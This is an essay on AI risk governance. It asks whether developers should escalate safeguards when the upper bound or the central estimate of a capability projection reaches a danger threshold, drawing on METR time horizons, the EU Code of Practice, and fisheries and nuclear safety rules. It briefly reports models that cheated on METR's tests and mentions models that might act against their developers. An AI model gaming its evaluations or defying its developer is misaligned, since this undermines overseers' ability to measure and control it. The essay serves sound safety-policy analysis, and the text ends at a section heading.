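# Escalating on the upper bound of an AI capability projection instead of its central estimate

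## Capability projections, uncertainty bands and escalation rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for abilities that could contribute to very large harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Each company has published a safety framework that names levels of these abilities and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. Because the abilities grow fast and some safeguards take months to build, developers and outside evaluators have started to project the abilities some months ahead, so that work on the safeguards can begin in time.

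A capability projection has a central estimate and an uncertainty band around it. The central estimate is the median, meaning the true value is as likely to turn out above it as below. The top of the band can reach a dangerous level many months before the median does, so the company has to decide which of the two triggers escalation. *Escalation* means a response the company agreed on in advance: testing further, notifying the board, building safeguards, or pausing training or release.

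### Thresholds and indicators

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares other quantities that frameworks could use. Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, because better algorithms produce more capable models with less compute. Estimates of risk, in deaths or economic damage, come closest to what matters but are currently very hard to produce. Most frameworks use capability as a compromise. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical threshold for capability that could open new ones.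 Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

Thresholds of this kind are too abstract to measure directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which lays out Google DeepMind's thinking, gives the example of a model that could help an amateur build a bioweapon. Evaluators cannot test this from end to end, but they can check whether the model helps a person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. The score is an indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for the capability. The developer then has to judge which score corresponds to the threshold, and that judgement can also be badly wrong.

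The most commonly projected indicator is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt each task several times. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how hard the tasks are, and that models usually finish them several times faster than a person would. The current suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026),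 a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes.

The reasoning about bands is the same whichever indicator a company picks. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one shared metric for the industry.

### From past measurements to a projection

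Time horizons have grown exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Exponential growth forms a straight line on a log scale, where each doubling covers the same distance. An analyst projects the horizon by fitting this line and extending it.

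*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends its fitted lines to the dates on which the horizon would equal a working day of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. To get an uncertainty band, the paper redraws its set of models at random 10,000 times, refits the line each time, and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The upper bound of the band is the value that 95% of the refitted lines fall at or below, so one line in twenty goes higher.

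An uncertainty band also covers only the sources of error that the analyst included. *The Customer Is the Builder* states that its bands reflect variation among the chosen models and leave out uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks. A straight-line projection assumes a constant pace, but the pace does change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models in October 2026 at nearly twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

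The last step is to compare the projected value with the threshold. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared a worst-case six-month projection with the level it considered dangerous.

### Why the projected value matters more than today's

Lead time is how long a company needs to put a response in place after ordering it. If the lead time is *L* months and the indicator doubles every *D* months, the indicator will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the response is ready. With six months of lead time and a doubling every four months, that factor is 2.8. The relevant number to compare with the threshold is therefore the indicator's projected value *L* months from now, the earliest date on which safeguards ordered today could be ready. Today's score shows only whether the company needs safeguards now, when it is too late to put them in place.

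Developers already allow for this in a rougher way. Shah and colleagues describe the practice of leaving a safety buffer, in which the developer picks a test score that should fall some months, or some amount of training, short of the threshold, and starts preparing when a model reaches it. A buffer is a simple form of projection, because the developer has to assume a rate of growth to decide which score is six months short.

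Escalation can go wrong in two ways. A late escalation is one where the indicator reaches the threshold before the response is in place. A false alarm is one where the indicator has not reached the threshold by the projected date, even if it does so later. Much of the disagreement about uncertainty bands is about how many times worse a late escalation is than a false alarm.

### Three rules for escalating

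A company can tie its response to any of the following events.

- **A demonstrated crossing.** The company escalates when a model that it has built and tested scores at or above the threshold.
- **The central estimate.** The company escalates when the median projection, for the date at which the response could be ready, reaches the threshold.
- **The upper bound.** The company escalates when a high percentile of that same projection, such as the 95th or the 97.5th, reaches the threshold.

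Waiting for a demonstrated crossing can be reasonable, because a company can keep a finished model on its own servers while it builds the safeguards. The lead time then only delays the release. Whether this works depends on the kind of danger. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that thorough tests before release could in principle catch a model that criminals might misuse, provided that nobody steals it first. They do not think the same holds for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because training it and using it inside the company could do the damage before release.

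The central-estimate rule and the upper-bound rule are the same rule with different trigger percentiles. The trigger percentile is the percentile of the projection that has to reach the threshold before the company escalates. The projected chance of reaching the threshold is 5% when the 95th percentile is exactly at the threshold, and 50% when the median is. The trigger percentile therefore sets how likely a crossing has to be before the company escalates.

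Upper-bound rules are used in computer network monitoring. *Large Scale Automated Forecasting for Monitoring Network Safety and Security* (Naveiro, Rodríguez and Ríos Insua, 2018) describes software that monitors the devices on a network. An operator might set a warning level for a storage disk at 90% full and a critical level at 95%. The system raises an alarm when the forecast interval includes either level, even if the point forecast is still well below it. The operator can widen or narrow the interval according to the device's value and how many false positives the organisation can tolerate. However, this software has far more data to forecast from than AI capability projections do. It takes readings every few minutes, while METR's revised series of January 2026 covered 14 models.

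### Uncertainty about a model that already exists

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In a sense, this was a statement about the upper bound of an uncertainty band, but the uncertainty was about how capable an existing model already was.

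Barnett and Thiergart separate the evaluation of existing models from the forecasting of future ones, which matters here because different evidence is relevant to each. The main difficulty with evaluating an existing model is that tests establish only a lower bound on its abilities. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark when researchers first ran it. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. More thorough testing can expose such hidden ability, but no amount of testing can settle how fast the next models will improve, so anyone making a projection has to guess that rate.

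A projection starts from an estimate of current capability, so it carries over any uncertainty in that estimate. METR, for example, estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. But a company that takes precautions with a finished model because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability does not, by doing so, adopt an upper-bound rule for models it has not yet built.

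### An invented example

A hypothetical developer uses the 50% time horizon of its best model as its indicator. The horizon is 4 hours today and doubles every 4 months. The developer's capability threshold is a horizon of 16 hours, and the safeguards required at that threshold take 6 months to build. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the median projected horizon at the earliest the safeguards could be ready is 4 × 2^1.5, or about 11.3 hours.

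The projection is normal on a log scale, meaning that its probabilities form a bell curve when the possible values are spaced so that every doubling takes up the same distance. The curve is centred on 11.3 hours. Its standard deviation, which measures its width, is one doubling, so about two-thirds of the probability lies within one doubling of the centre, between 5.7 and 22.6 hours.

The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the upper bound is 11.3 × 2^1.645, or about 35 hours. The 16-hour threshold is half a doubling above the central estimate of 11.3 hours, which here equals half a standard deviation. About 31% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the developer has about a 31% chance of reaching the threshold by the time its safeguards could be ready.

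The numbers are round but plausible. A doubling every 4 months is close to the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half a doubling. A six-month projection adds uncertainty about future growth, so a standard deviation of one full doubling seems a reasonable guess. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so a real developer that waited for a demonstrated crossing of the threshold would be relying on the test where it is weakest.

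On today's figures, only the upper-bound rule triggers escalation, because the upper bound of 35 hours is above the 16-hour threshold and the central estimate of 11.3 hours is below it. The table shows when each rule would trigger escalation if growth followed the trend exactly and the six-month projection always had the same spread.

| Rule | Measured horizon when it fires | Date it fires | Safeguards ready | Chance, when it fires, that the threshold comes first |
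|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (95th percentile) | 1.8 hours | 4.6 months ago | 1.4 months from now | 5% |
| Central estimate | 5.7 hours | 2 months from now | 8 months from now | 50% |
| Demonstrated crossing | 16 hours | 8 months from now | 14 months from now | Already crossed |

Suppose the developer had no rule until today and orders the safeguards now. They will be ready in six months, and there is a 31% chance that the escalation is late and a 69% chance that it is a false alarm. If the model follows the trend line, it will reach 16 hours in the eighth month, so the escalation would be a false alarm, with the safeguards ready only two months early.

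## The case for acting on the upper bound

The main argument for acting on the upper bound is that a company following the central estimate will have its safeguards ready too late about half the time, even with better forecasting.

### How often each rule is late

In the invented example, the central-estimate rule triggers escalation when there is a 50% chance that the horizon will pass 16 hours before the safeguards are ready. A more accurate projection would not change that probability. If the developer halved the width of its uncertainty band, its safeguards would still be late half the time, though by less.

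The upper-bound rule triggers escalation when there is only a 5% chance that the capability has reached the threshold. This happens earlier than under the central-estimate rule, and the lead time is the product of three numbers: how many standard deviations the trigger percentile lies above the median, the size of a standard deviation in doublings, and the doubling time. For the 95th percentile in the example, that is 1.645 × 1 × 4 months, or about 6.6 months. The table gives the lead time for other percentiles.

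| Trigger percentile | Chance of late escalation | Head start over the central estimate | Measured horizon when the rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | None | 5.7 hours |
| 75th | 25% | 2.7 months | 3.5 hours |
| 90th | 10% | 5.1 months | 2.3 hours |
| 95th | 5% | 6.6 months | 1.8 hours |
| 97.5th | 2.5% | 7.8 months | 1.5 hours |

Each halving of the risk takes less extra warning time as the percentile rises. Cutting the risk from 50% to 25% takes 2.7 months, while cutting it from 5% to 2.5% takes only about 1.3. These figures assume that the band has the right width.

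When escalation is late, it is also later under the central-estimate rule than under the upper-bound rule. In the median late case under the central-estimate rule, the company goes without the safeguards for nearly three months, and the horizon has reached about 25 hours by the time they are ready. Under the upper-bound rule, the gap is a little over one month and the horizon has reached about 20 hours.

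The head start also protects against delays in building the safeguards. If they take eight months instead of six, there is time for another half a doubling, which raises the chance of being late from 50% to 69% under the central-estimate rule and from 5% to 13% under the upper-bound rule.

A company will probably face several thresholds in succession. If its errors were independent, a company using the central estimate would have a 12.5% chance of being on time for three in a row, and one using the 95th percentile would have an 86% chance. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an analyst who underestimates the growth rate once may well do so again. This makes the company more likely to be on time for all three thresholds, but also more likely to be late for all three, than if the errors were independent.

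A company could instead keep the central estimate and project it further ahead, but this fixed buffer would not adjust when the uncertainty changes. In the example, a median projected 12.6 months ahead would trigger escalation on the same day as a 95th percentile projected six months ahead. If the standard deviation grew to two doublings, the extra 6.6 months would leave the company late about one time in five. The percentile rule would trigger escalation earlier and keep the chance of being late at 5%. Anthropic once used a fixed buffer, measured in training compute, and later abandoned it.

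The upper-bound rule also gives more reassurance when it does not call for action, because the developer then knows that the chance of safeguards ordered now being late is below 5%. In the example, the central-estimate rule calls for no action today even though that chance is 31%.

### METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used the upper bound of a four-step projection to give this kind of reassurance about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR asked whether models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or could acquire computing resources and keep themselves running without human help. Either ability could cause harm before a model's release, so METR considered future models as well as the finished one.

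1. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon on a set of 170 tasks. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes.
2. METR then ran a hierarchical bootstrap. This is the random redrawing described earlier, done at nested levels, for example the tasks first and then the attempts at each task. Each redraw gave a horizon for the model together with a growth rate for OpenAI's models.
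3. Within each redraw, METR extended the growth from a starting point 60 days in the past. This allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release.
4. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR also refers to two long-run trends, one in which the horizon doubles every seven months and one in which it doubles every four. April 2026 is about seven months after the shifted starting point, so the measured horizon would grow to 5.4 hours on the slower trend and about 9 hours on the faster one. The upper bound is therefore about 1.5 to 2.5 times a simple central projection.

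METR then allowed a further margin by basing its argument on a 20-hour horizon, which it expected to exceed the upper bound from most ways of extrapolating under the same assumptions. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time on tasks that take a skilled engineer longer than that, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR expected the horizon for 80% success to be about a quarter as long.

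METR also argued that models do better on its tests than in messier real settings, where they had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A tenfold speed-up of research would need nearly full automation, because reviewing code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write. METR concluded that the risk from models that stayed on the trend was very low.

METR used the upper bound to justify not escalating. A rule that requires a company to act when the upper bound reaches the threshold also allows it to hold off while the upper bound is below the threshold. A central estimate would have been a much weaker justification, because the median can be below the dangerous level even when there is a 49% chance of reaching it.

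The 2.5% chance of exceeding the bound applies only if the trend continues. METR assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power, but said it could not rule these out. If there were a 10% chance of a break in the trend, and half of such breaks carried the horizon past the bound, the overall chance would be about 7%, nearly three times as high. METR noted that it had been making projections of this kind for only about eight months, and its later measurements provide a first check on them.

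The bound also depends on how METR scored the tests. METR counted a run as a failure if the model had clearly cheated. If it had accepted those runs and dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. That upper limit, for a model that already existed, is higher than the projected worst case for April 2026. METR thought even this was far from concerning, and it had good reasons for disqualifying the cheating. Still, a scoring decision that the bootstrap does not vary can move an upper bound by several hours.

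Outsiders cannot fully check the 20-hour figure either. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything about the subject, then received confidential information that it said supported the 20-hour bound. METR did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances. A company that relies on an upper bound to justify not escalating would make a stronger case if others could examine the assumptions behind the bound.

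### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

A European Union code asks developers to allow for uncertainty of this kind. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

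Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* calls on developers to define tiers for "systemic risks", which are risks from the most advanced models. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, so they work much like capability thresholds. Measure 1.1 requires each developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A recital on the precautionary principle adds that developers should consider extrapolations of research trends when they identify risks.

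Measure 4.1 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose earlier projections were too low should widen its margin.

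Measure 4.2 also requires a developer to act before proceeding if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will soon be unacceptable, even if they are acceptable now. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must report the details of its safety margins to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

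These provisions support some allowance for uncertainty, but they do not require an upper-bound rule. The code does not specify a percentile, and a developer could argue that a central estimate with a fixed buffer provides an appropriate margin. A developer that acted on the median with no buffer would find it harder to show that it had a safety margin. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also open to interpretation. A 31% chance of crossing a threshold within six months seems foreseeable in the ordinary sense, and a 5% chance might be too.

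Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that in 2026 the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce discussed structured methods for estimating when a developer will exceed its highest tier so far. The Commission was considering aggregate industry forecasts covering computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data availability. Aggregate forecasts could be especially useful for estimating the upper bound, because a single company has few models of its own from which to estimate a rare outcome. They would also make it harder for a company to choose the trend that gave the most convenient date.

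On 17 July 2026, the GPAI Signatory Taskforce discussed clauses that let a company proceed because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A clause like this could make an upper-bound rule ineffective, because a company might escalate on time and then cite a rival's release as a reason to continue.

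### The precautionary level in fisheries

Fisheries scientists have used a rule of this form for years. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, sets a limit called B_lim for the total weight of adult fish in a stock. Below this limit, the stock may not produce enough young to sustain itself. Scientists can only estimate the total weight, so the true figure may be below the limit even when the estimate is above it.

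The technical guidelines in ICES (2017) therefore use a second, higher level, B_pa, where "pa" stands for precautionary approach. Magnusson, in *Bpa from Blim*, gives the formula:

B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock in the latest year. If the estimate is at or above B_pa, scientists can be at least 95% sure that the stock is above B_lim. A less certain estimate has to be further above B_lim to give the same assurance. With a limit of 100,000 tonnes, for example, B_pa is about 139,000 tonnes if σ is 0.2 and about 193,000 tonnes if σ is 0.4.

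The number 1.645 is the same one as in the invented AI example. The danger for fish lies below the limit, so ICES multiplies. For an AI capability the danger lies above the threshold, so the company divides:

trigger level = threshold ÷ exp(1.645σ)

In the example, σ is one doubling, or about 0.69, which puts the trigger level at 5.1 hours. The company escalates when the median projection reaches that level, which is also when the 95th percentile reaches 16 hours. An upper-bound rule is therefore a central-estimate rule with a lower threshold, and the gap between the two thresholds depends on how uncertain the projection is.

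### The 95/95 criterion in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators apply a similar test to reactor cooling after an accident. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel heats up until the emergency system can cool it again. US rules cap the calculated peak cladding temperature at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) describes how an operator can show compliance with a realistic calculation, as long as it also quantifies the uncertainty. The calculation must show a 95% probability that the plant stays within the limit.

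For errors that follow a bell curve, the guide accepts a simple test:

best estimate + 2σ ≤ 2,200°F

A plant with a best estimate of 1,800°F passes if σ is 150°F and fails if σ is 250°F. The NRC uses two standard deviations instead of 1.645 to allow for uncertainty about the distribution's shape.

Later practice often adds a second requirement, the 95/95 criterion. The analyst must show, with 95% confidence, that the calculated value is at or above the true 95th percentile. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes the test as a 95% probability, at a stated confidence level, that the temperature stays within 1,200°C. A common way to meet the criterion is to run the computer model with randomly varied inputs and take the highest result. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below the true 95th percentile, so the chance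 that at least one of *n* runs lands above it is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which first exceeds 95% at 59 runs.

The second requirement guards against relying on too few results, but it also adds caution. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested the 59-run method on a distribution whose true 95th percentile was 1.645. The method gave 2.313, about 41% too high.

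The NRC introduced realistic calculations because its earlier rules, from 1974, had been too cautious. Those rules required pessimistic assumptions within the calculation, and research later showed that actual temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. The NRC found that the rules restricted how some plants could operate and diverted staff from more relevant safety work to analysing conditions known to be physically unrealistic. Under the 1989 guide, the model should predict the average of the experimental data, and most of the caution is added at the end as a stated percentile.

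This history supports an upper-bound rule over a worst-case calculation, but it also suggests that METR added caution in too many places: the 60-day shift, the 97.5th percentile, the rounding up to 20 hours, and the treatment of test scores as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. Each choice is defensible, but together they make it hard to say how likely a model is to exceed the final figure. A company that plans to escalate on a particular percentile would do better to make its central projection as realistic as it can and apply the margin once.

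### How far the likeness holds

The fisheries and nuclear rules show that public bodies have long acted on a bound when error in one direction is much worse than error in the other, and that such a rule can be simple enough to write down in advance. Their similarity to the case of AI projections is weaker when it comes to evidence.

Nuclear analysts can compare their models with experiments. The NRC warns against extending formulas beyond their tested range, and it requires any such extension to count towards the uncertainty. A capability projection always extends beyond the tested range, because nobody can measure next year's models. Nuclear analysts can also run their computer model another 59 times. METR's revised series had 14 models. If an analyst had 14 independent past errors, the largest would have only a 51% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile. Collecting 59 errors from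 consecutive six-month projections would take almost 30 years.

AI projections also go out of date faster than fisheries reference points. ICES considers some of its reference points valid for up to five to ten years, because ecosystems change (*Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities*, 2022). METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months to 131 days or less in under a year, partly because METR looked at more recent models. An AI company would need to recalculate its band every few months.

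Another difference is that the nuclear 5% applies only if the pipe breaks. If that happened once in 10,000 years of operation, a plant with exactly a 5% chance would exceed the temperature limit about once in 200,000 years. If AI capabilities keep growing, a model will eventually cross the threshold, and the 5% is the chance that the safeguards will not be ready when it does. A developer that adopts the 95th percentile from nuclear safety therefore accepts a much larger chance of exceeding its limit than a nuclear plant does, though crossing a capability threshold does not always lead to harm.

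A fixed percentile can also trigger action that has little effect. ICES (2022) considers fish stocks that have more than a 5% risk of falling below B_lim even if all fishing stops. A single AI company may be in a similar position when its rivals are approaching the same capability. It can secure its own models in time, but escalating will not stop its rivals from developing the capability.

Neither field provides a calculation that would justify an AI company's choice of 95% over 90% or 99%. The NRC says it chose 95% mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice.

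## The case for acting on the central estimate

Supporters of the central estimate think a company should work from its most accurate projection and decide separately how cautious to be. The fullest version of their argument comes from a dispute about regulating cancer risks in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates chemicals whose risks it can estimate only roughly. In the 1980s it based its decisions on a "plausible upper bound", a figure the true risk is very unlikely to exceed.

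In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that relying on cautious risk estimates wasted money and might even leave the public less safe. In 1994 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, could not agree on the question and printed two opposing appendices to its report. In one, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel defended cautious estimates as long as scientists found them plausible. McClellan and North replied in the other, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*.

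### Separating the evidence from the caution

An upper bound combines what analysts know about a risk with a decision about how much risk to accept. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that EPA officials usually saw only the combined figure, and rarely the most likely estimate or the range. The analysts had already made a long series of choices that each raised the figure. For example, they often assumed that plants ran at full capacity, and they counted benign tumours in test animals along with malignant ones. McClellan and North warned that if officials receive a single cautious number, the people who chose its assumptions will in effect set the policy.

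A company's board could be in the same position. In the invented example, an analyst who reported only the upper bound would tell the board 35 hours, more than twice the 16-hour threshold. The board would not know that the median is 11.3 hours or that the chance of reaching the threshold is 31%.

Finkel answered that caution can be open. He thought an analyst who intends to report the 95th percentile and does so is being prudent, but one who reports the 99.9th by mistake is not. He opposed such mistakes too, and wanted officials to choose the percentile openly. An upper-bound rule largely meets the objection if it names its percentile in advance and shows the median alongside it, as long as its inputs contain no further hidden caution.

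Finkel also argued that a central estimate involves value judgements. He used the example of a taxi ride to the airport, with which an industry group had mocked the EPA's estimates. A traveller who would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late allows more time than her best estimate. If she allowed only the best estimate, she would be treating the two errors as equally bad. McClellan and North replied that most people would want to know more than one number: the drive normally takes 30 minutes, has a 20% chance of delays adding 10 to 30 minutes, and has a less than 5% chance of taking over an hour.

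That is better information, but the traveller still has to pick a time to leave, and any time she picks corresponds to some percentile. A company that writes its escalation rule in advance has to make the same kind of choice.

Many philosophers and statisticians think analysts cannot stay out of such choices, because they must weigh the consequences of error whenever they select a model or an input. But MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral assessment in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, arguing that the opposing view relies on hypothesis testing, which he considers a poor model for assessing risk.

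Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended the expected value rather than the median. The expected value is the average of the possible risks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it gives cancer to 10 in 100,000. The expected value is 1.9 in 100,000, which is far below the upper figure but almost twice the most likely one.

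The gap between the mean and the median grows with the uncertainty. Finkel calculated that when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and close to the 90th percentile. The best-known argument against upper bounds therefore does not show that a company should wait until the chance of a late escalation is 50%. Applied literally, it implies that the company should weight the 31% chance of a late escalation by the harm that would follow, which points towards choosing the percentile based on the consequences of error.

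### How cautious assumptions multiply

Several modest overestimates can multiply into a very large one. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a risk that is the product of five independent factors. If analysts double the expected value of each factor, the result is 32 times the expected risk. They also describe a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts considered only two values for each of three factors. The resulting estimates differed by a factor of 35,000.

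The same thing happens with percentiles. Suppose the uncertainty in the invented example comes from three independent factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.58 doublings: the model's current horizon, the growth over the next six months, and the gain from better tools. Their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives the original one doubling.

The 95th percentile of each factor is about 1.93 times its median. An analyst who multiplies the three 95th percentiles gets 7.2 times the median projection, or about 82 hours. The true 95th percentile of the projection is 35 hours. In standard deviations, the analyst's figure lies this far above the median:

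3 × 1.645 ÷ √3 = 2.85

That is the 99.8th percentile, so a company that believed it was accepting a 5% chance of escalating late would be accepting about 0.2%. It would escalate 11.4 months earlier than under the central-estimate rule, instead of 6.6 months earlier.

This is a good argument against a common way of calculating upper bounds, but the company can avoid the error by combining the factors before taking the percentile. METR did this for the current horizon and the growth rate in its bootstrap for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it then added further margins. Multiplying the percentiles also causes less error when the factors rise and fall together. If they did so perfectly, the product of the three 95th percentiles would equal the 95th percentile of the product.

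Finkel also replied that when a factor is uncertain by a factor of about 25 in either direction, its mean is roughly as high as its 95th percentile, so multiplying 95th percentiles does not overstate the expected risk by much. This argument works for some chemicals but not for a six-month AI projection, whose mean is only about 1.3 times its median in the invented example.

### Which risk gets attention first

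An upper bound rises when analysts know less, so a company that ranks its risks by their upper bounds may concentrate on the least studied risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, with A twice as dangerous as B. If analysts overestimate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and officials will restrict the wrong one.

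They thought this nearly happened in 1985, when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. Critics objected that the change might increase emissions of carcinogenic benzene. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers with more than 1,000 times the ordinary exposure. For lead, it had counted only effects that researchers had documented at or near current exposures. The lead rule survived partly because the gap between the two estimated risks was so large. The EPA thought the rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease, while even its cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cases a year.

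A developer could make a similar mistake by ranking capabilities by their upper bounds. Suppose its median projection for hacking is a quarter of a doubling below the threshold, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. For biological weapons, the median is two doublings below, with a standard deviation of two doublings because there are few good tests. The chance of reaching the threshold is 31% for hacking and 16% for biology. But the 95th percentile is about 1.5 times the threshold for hacking and 2.4 times for biology, so the developer would rank biology first.

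Ranking by medians can also fail. If further testing cut the standard deviation for hacking to an eighth of a doubling, the chance of hacking reaching its threshold would fall to about 2%. Biology would then be seven times as likely to reach its own threshold, even though its median would still be much further away. Finkel made the general point that medians and upper bounds can rank risks in opposite orders and that no single ranking is correct. He suggested using the same percentile throughout and also calculating central estimates for ranking. A company that cares about likelihood could rank its capabilities by their chance of reaching their thresholds.

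Acting on upper bounds favours poorly studied risks, but this is also less worrying when the response is more study. Both appendices accept cautious figures for screening chemicals to decide which deserve further study. McClellan and North give the example of formaldehyde. As researchers replaced general assumptions with measurements from rats and then monkeys, the upper bound on the cancer risk at one part per million fell from 1.6% to 0.033%. An AI company that tests a capability further when its upper bound reaches the threshold may find that it can put off the more expensive safeguards. But it has much less time for this than the decade or more that McClellan and North were prepared to allow for research.

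### Possible harm, likely harm and the risks of precaution

An upper-bound rule triggers when a crossing is possible, with a probability of perhaps 5%. The threshold usually describes something a model could help people do, not how likely they are to do it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

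If 1 in 100 unprotected crossings led to a catastrophe, a company acting at the 95th percentile would be responding to a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. That may well be worth acting on, but the company can't tell without a limit on acceptable risk. A company acting on the central estimate would wait until the chance was 1 in 200, and it would need the same kind of limit to judge whether that was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk limits and use them to help decide where the capability thresholds should be. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

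Precaution can also cause harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. That form requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. If a company holds back a model that is good at finding security flaws, network defenders can't use it. If it moves its security engineers onto safeguards for a capability that is still years away, fewer of them are protecting the models already in use.

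Regulators may overlook the harm from too much caution because nobody blames them for it. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration puts too much emphasis on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, partly to avoid blame. An AI company probably has the opposite incentive, because a false alarm mostly hurts the company itself, through lost sales and delayed products, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a late escalation.

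Sunstein's objection is also weaker against a percentile rule than against the precautionary principle. A company that acts at the 95th percentile has stated how likely a crossing must be before it responds, and it can choose a lower percentile for responses that do more harm. It still needs to compare the harms of acting and of not acting before it picks a percentile.

### Lowering the threshold by a fixed margin

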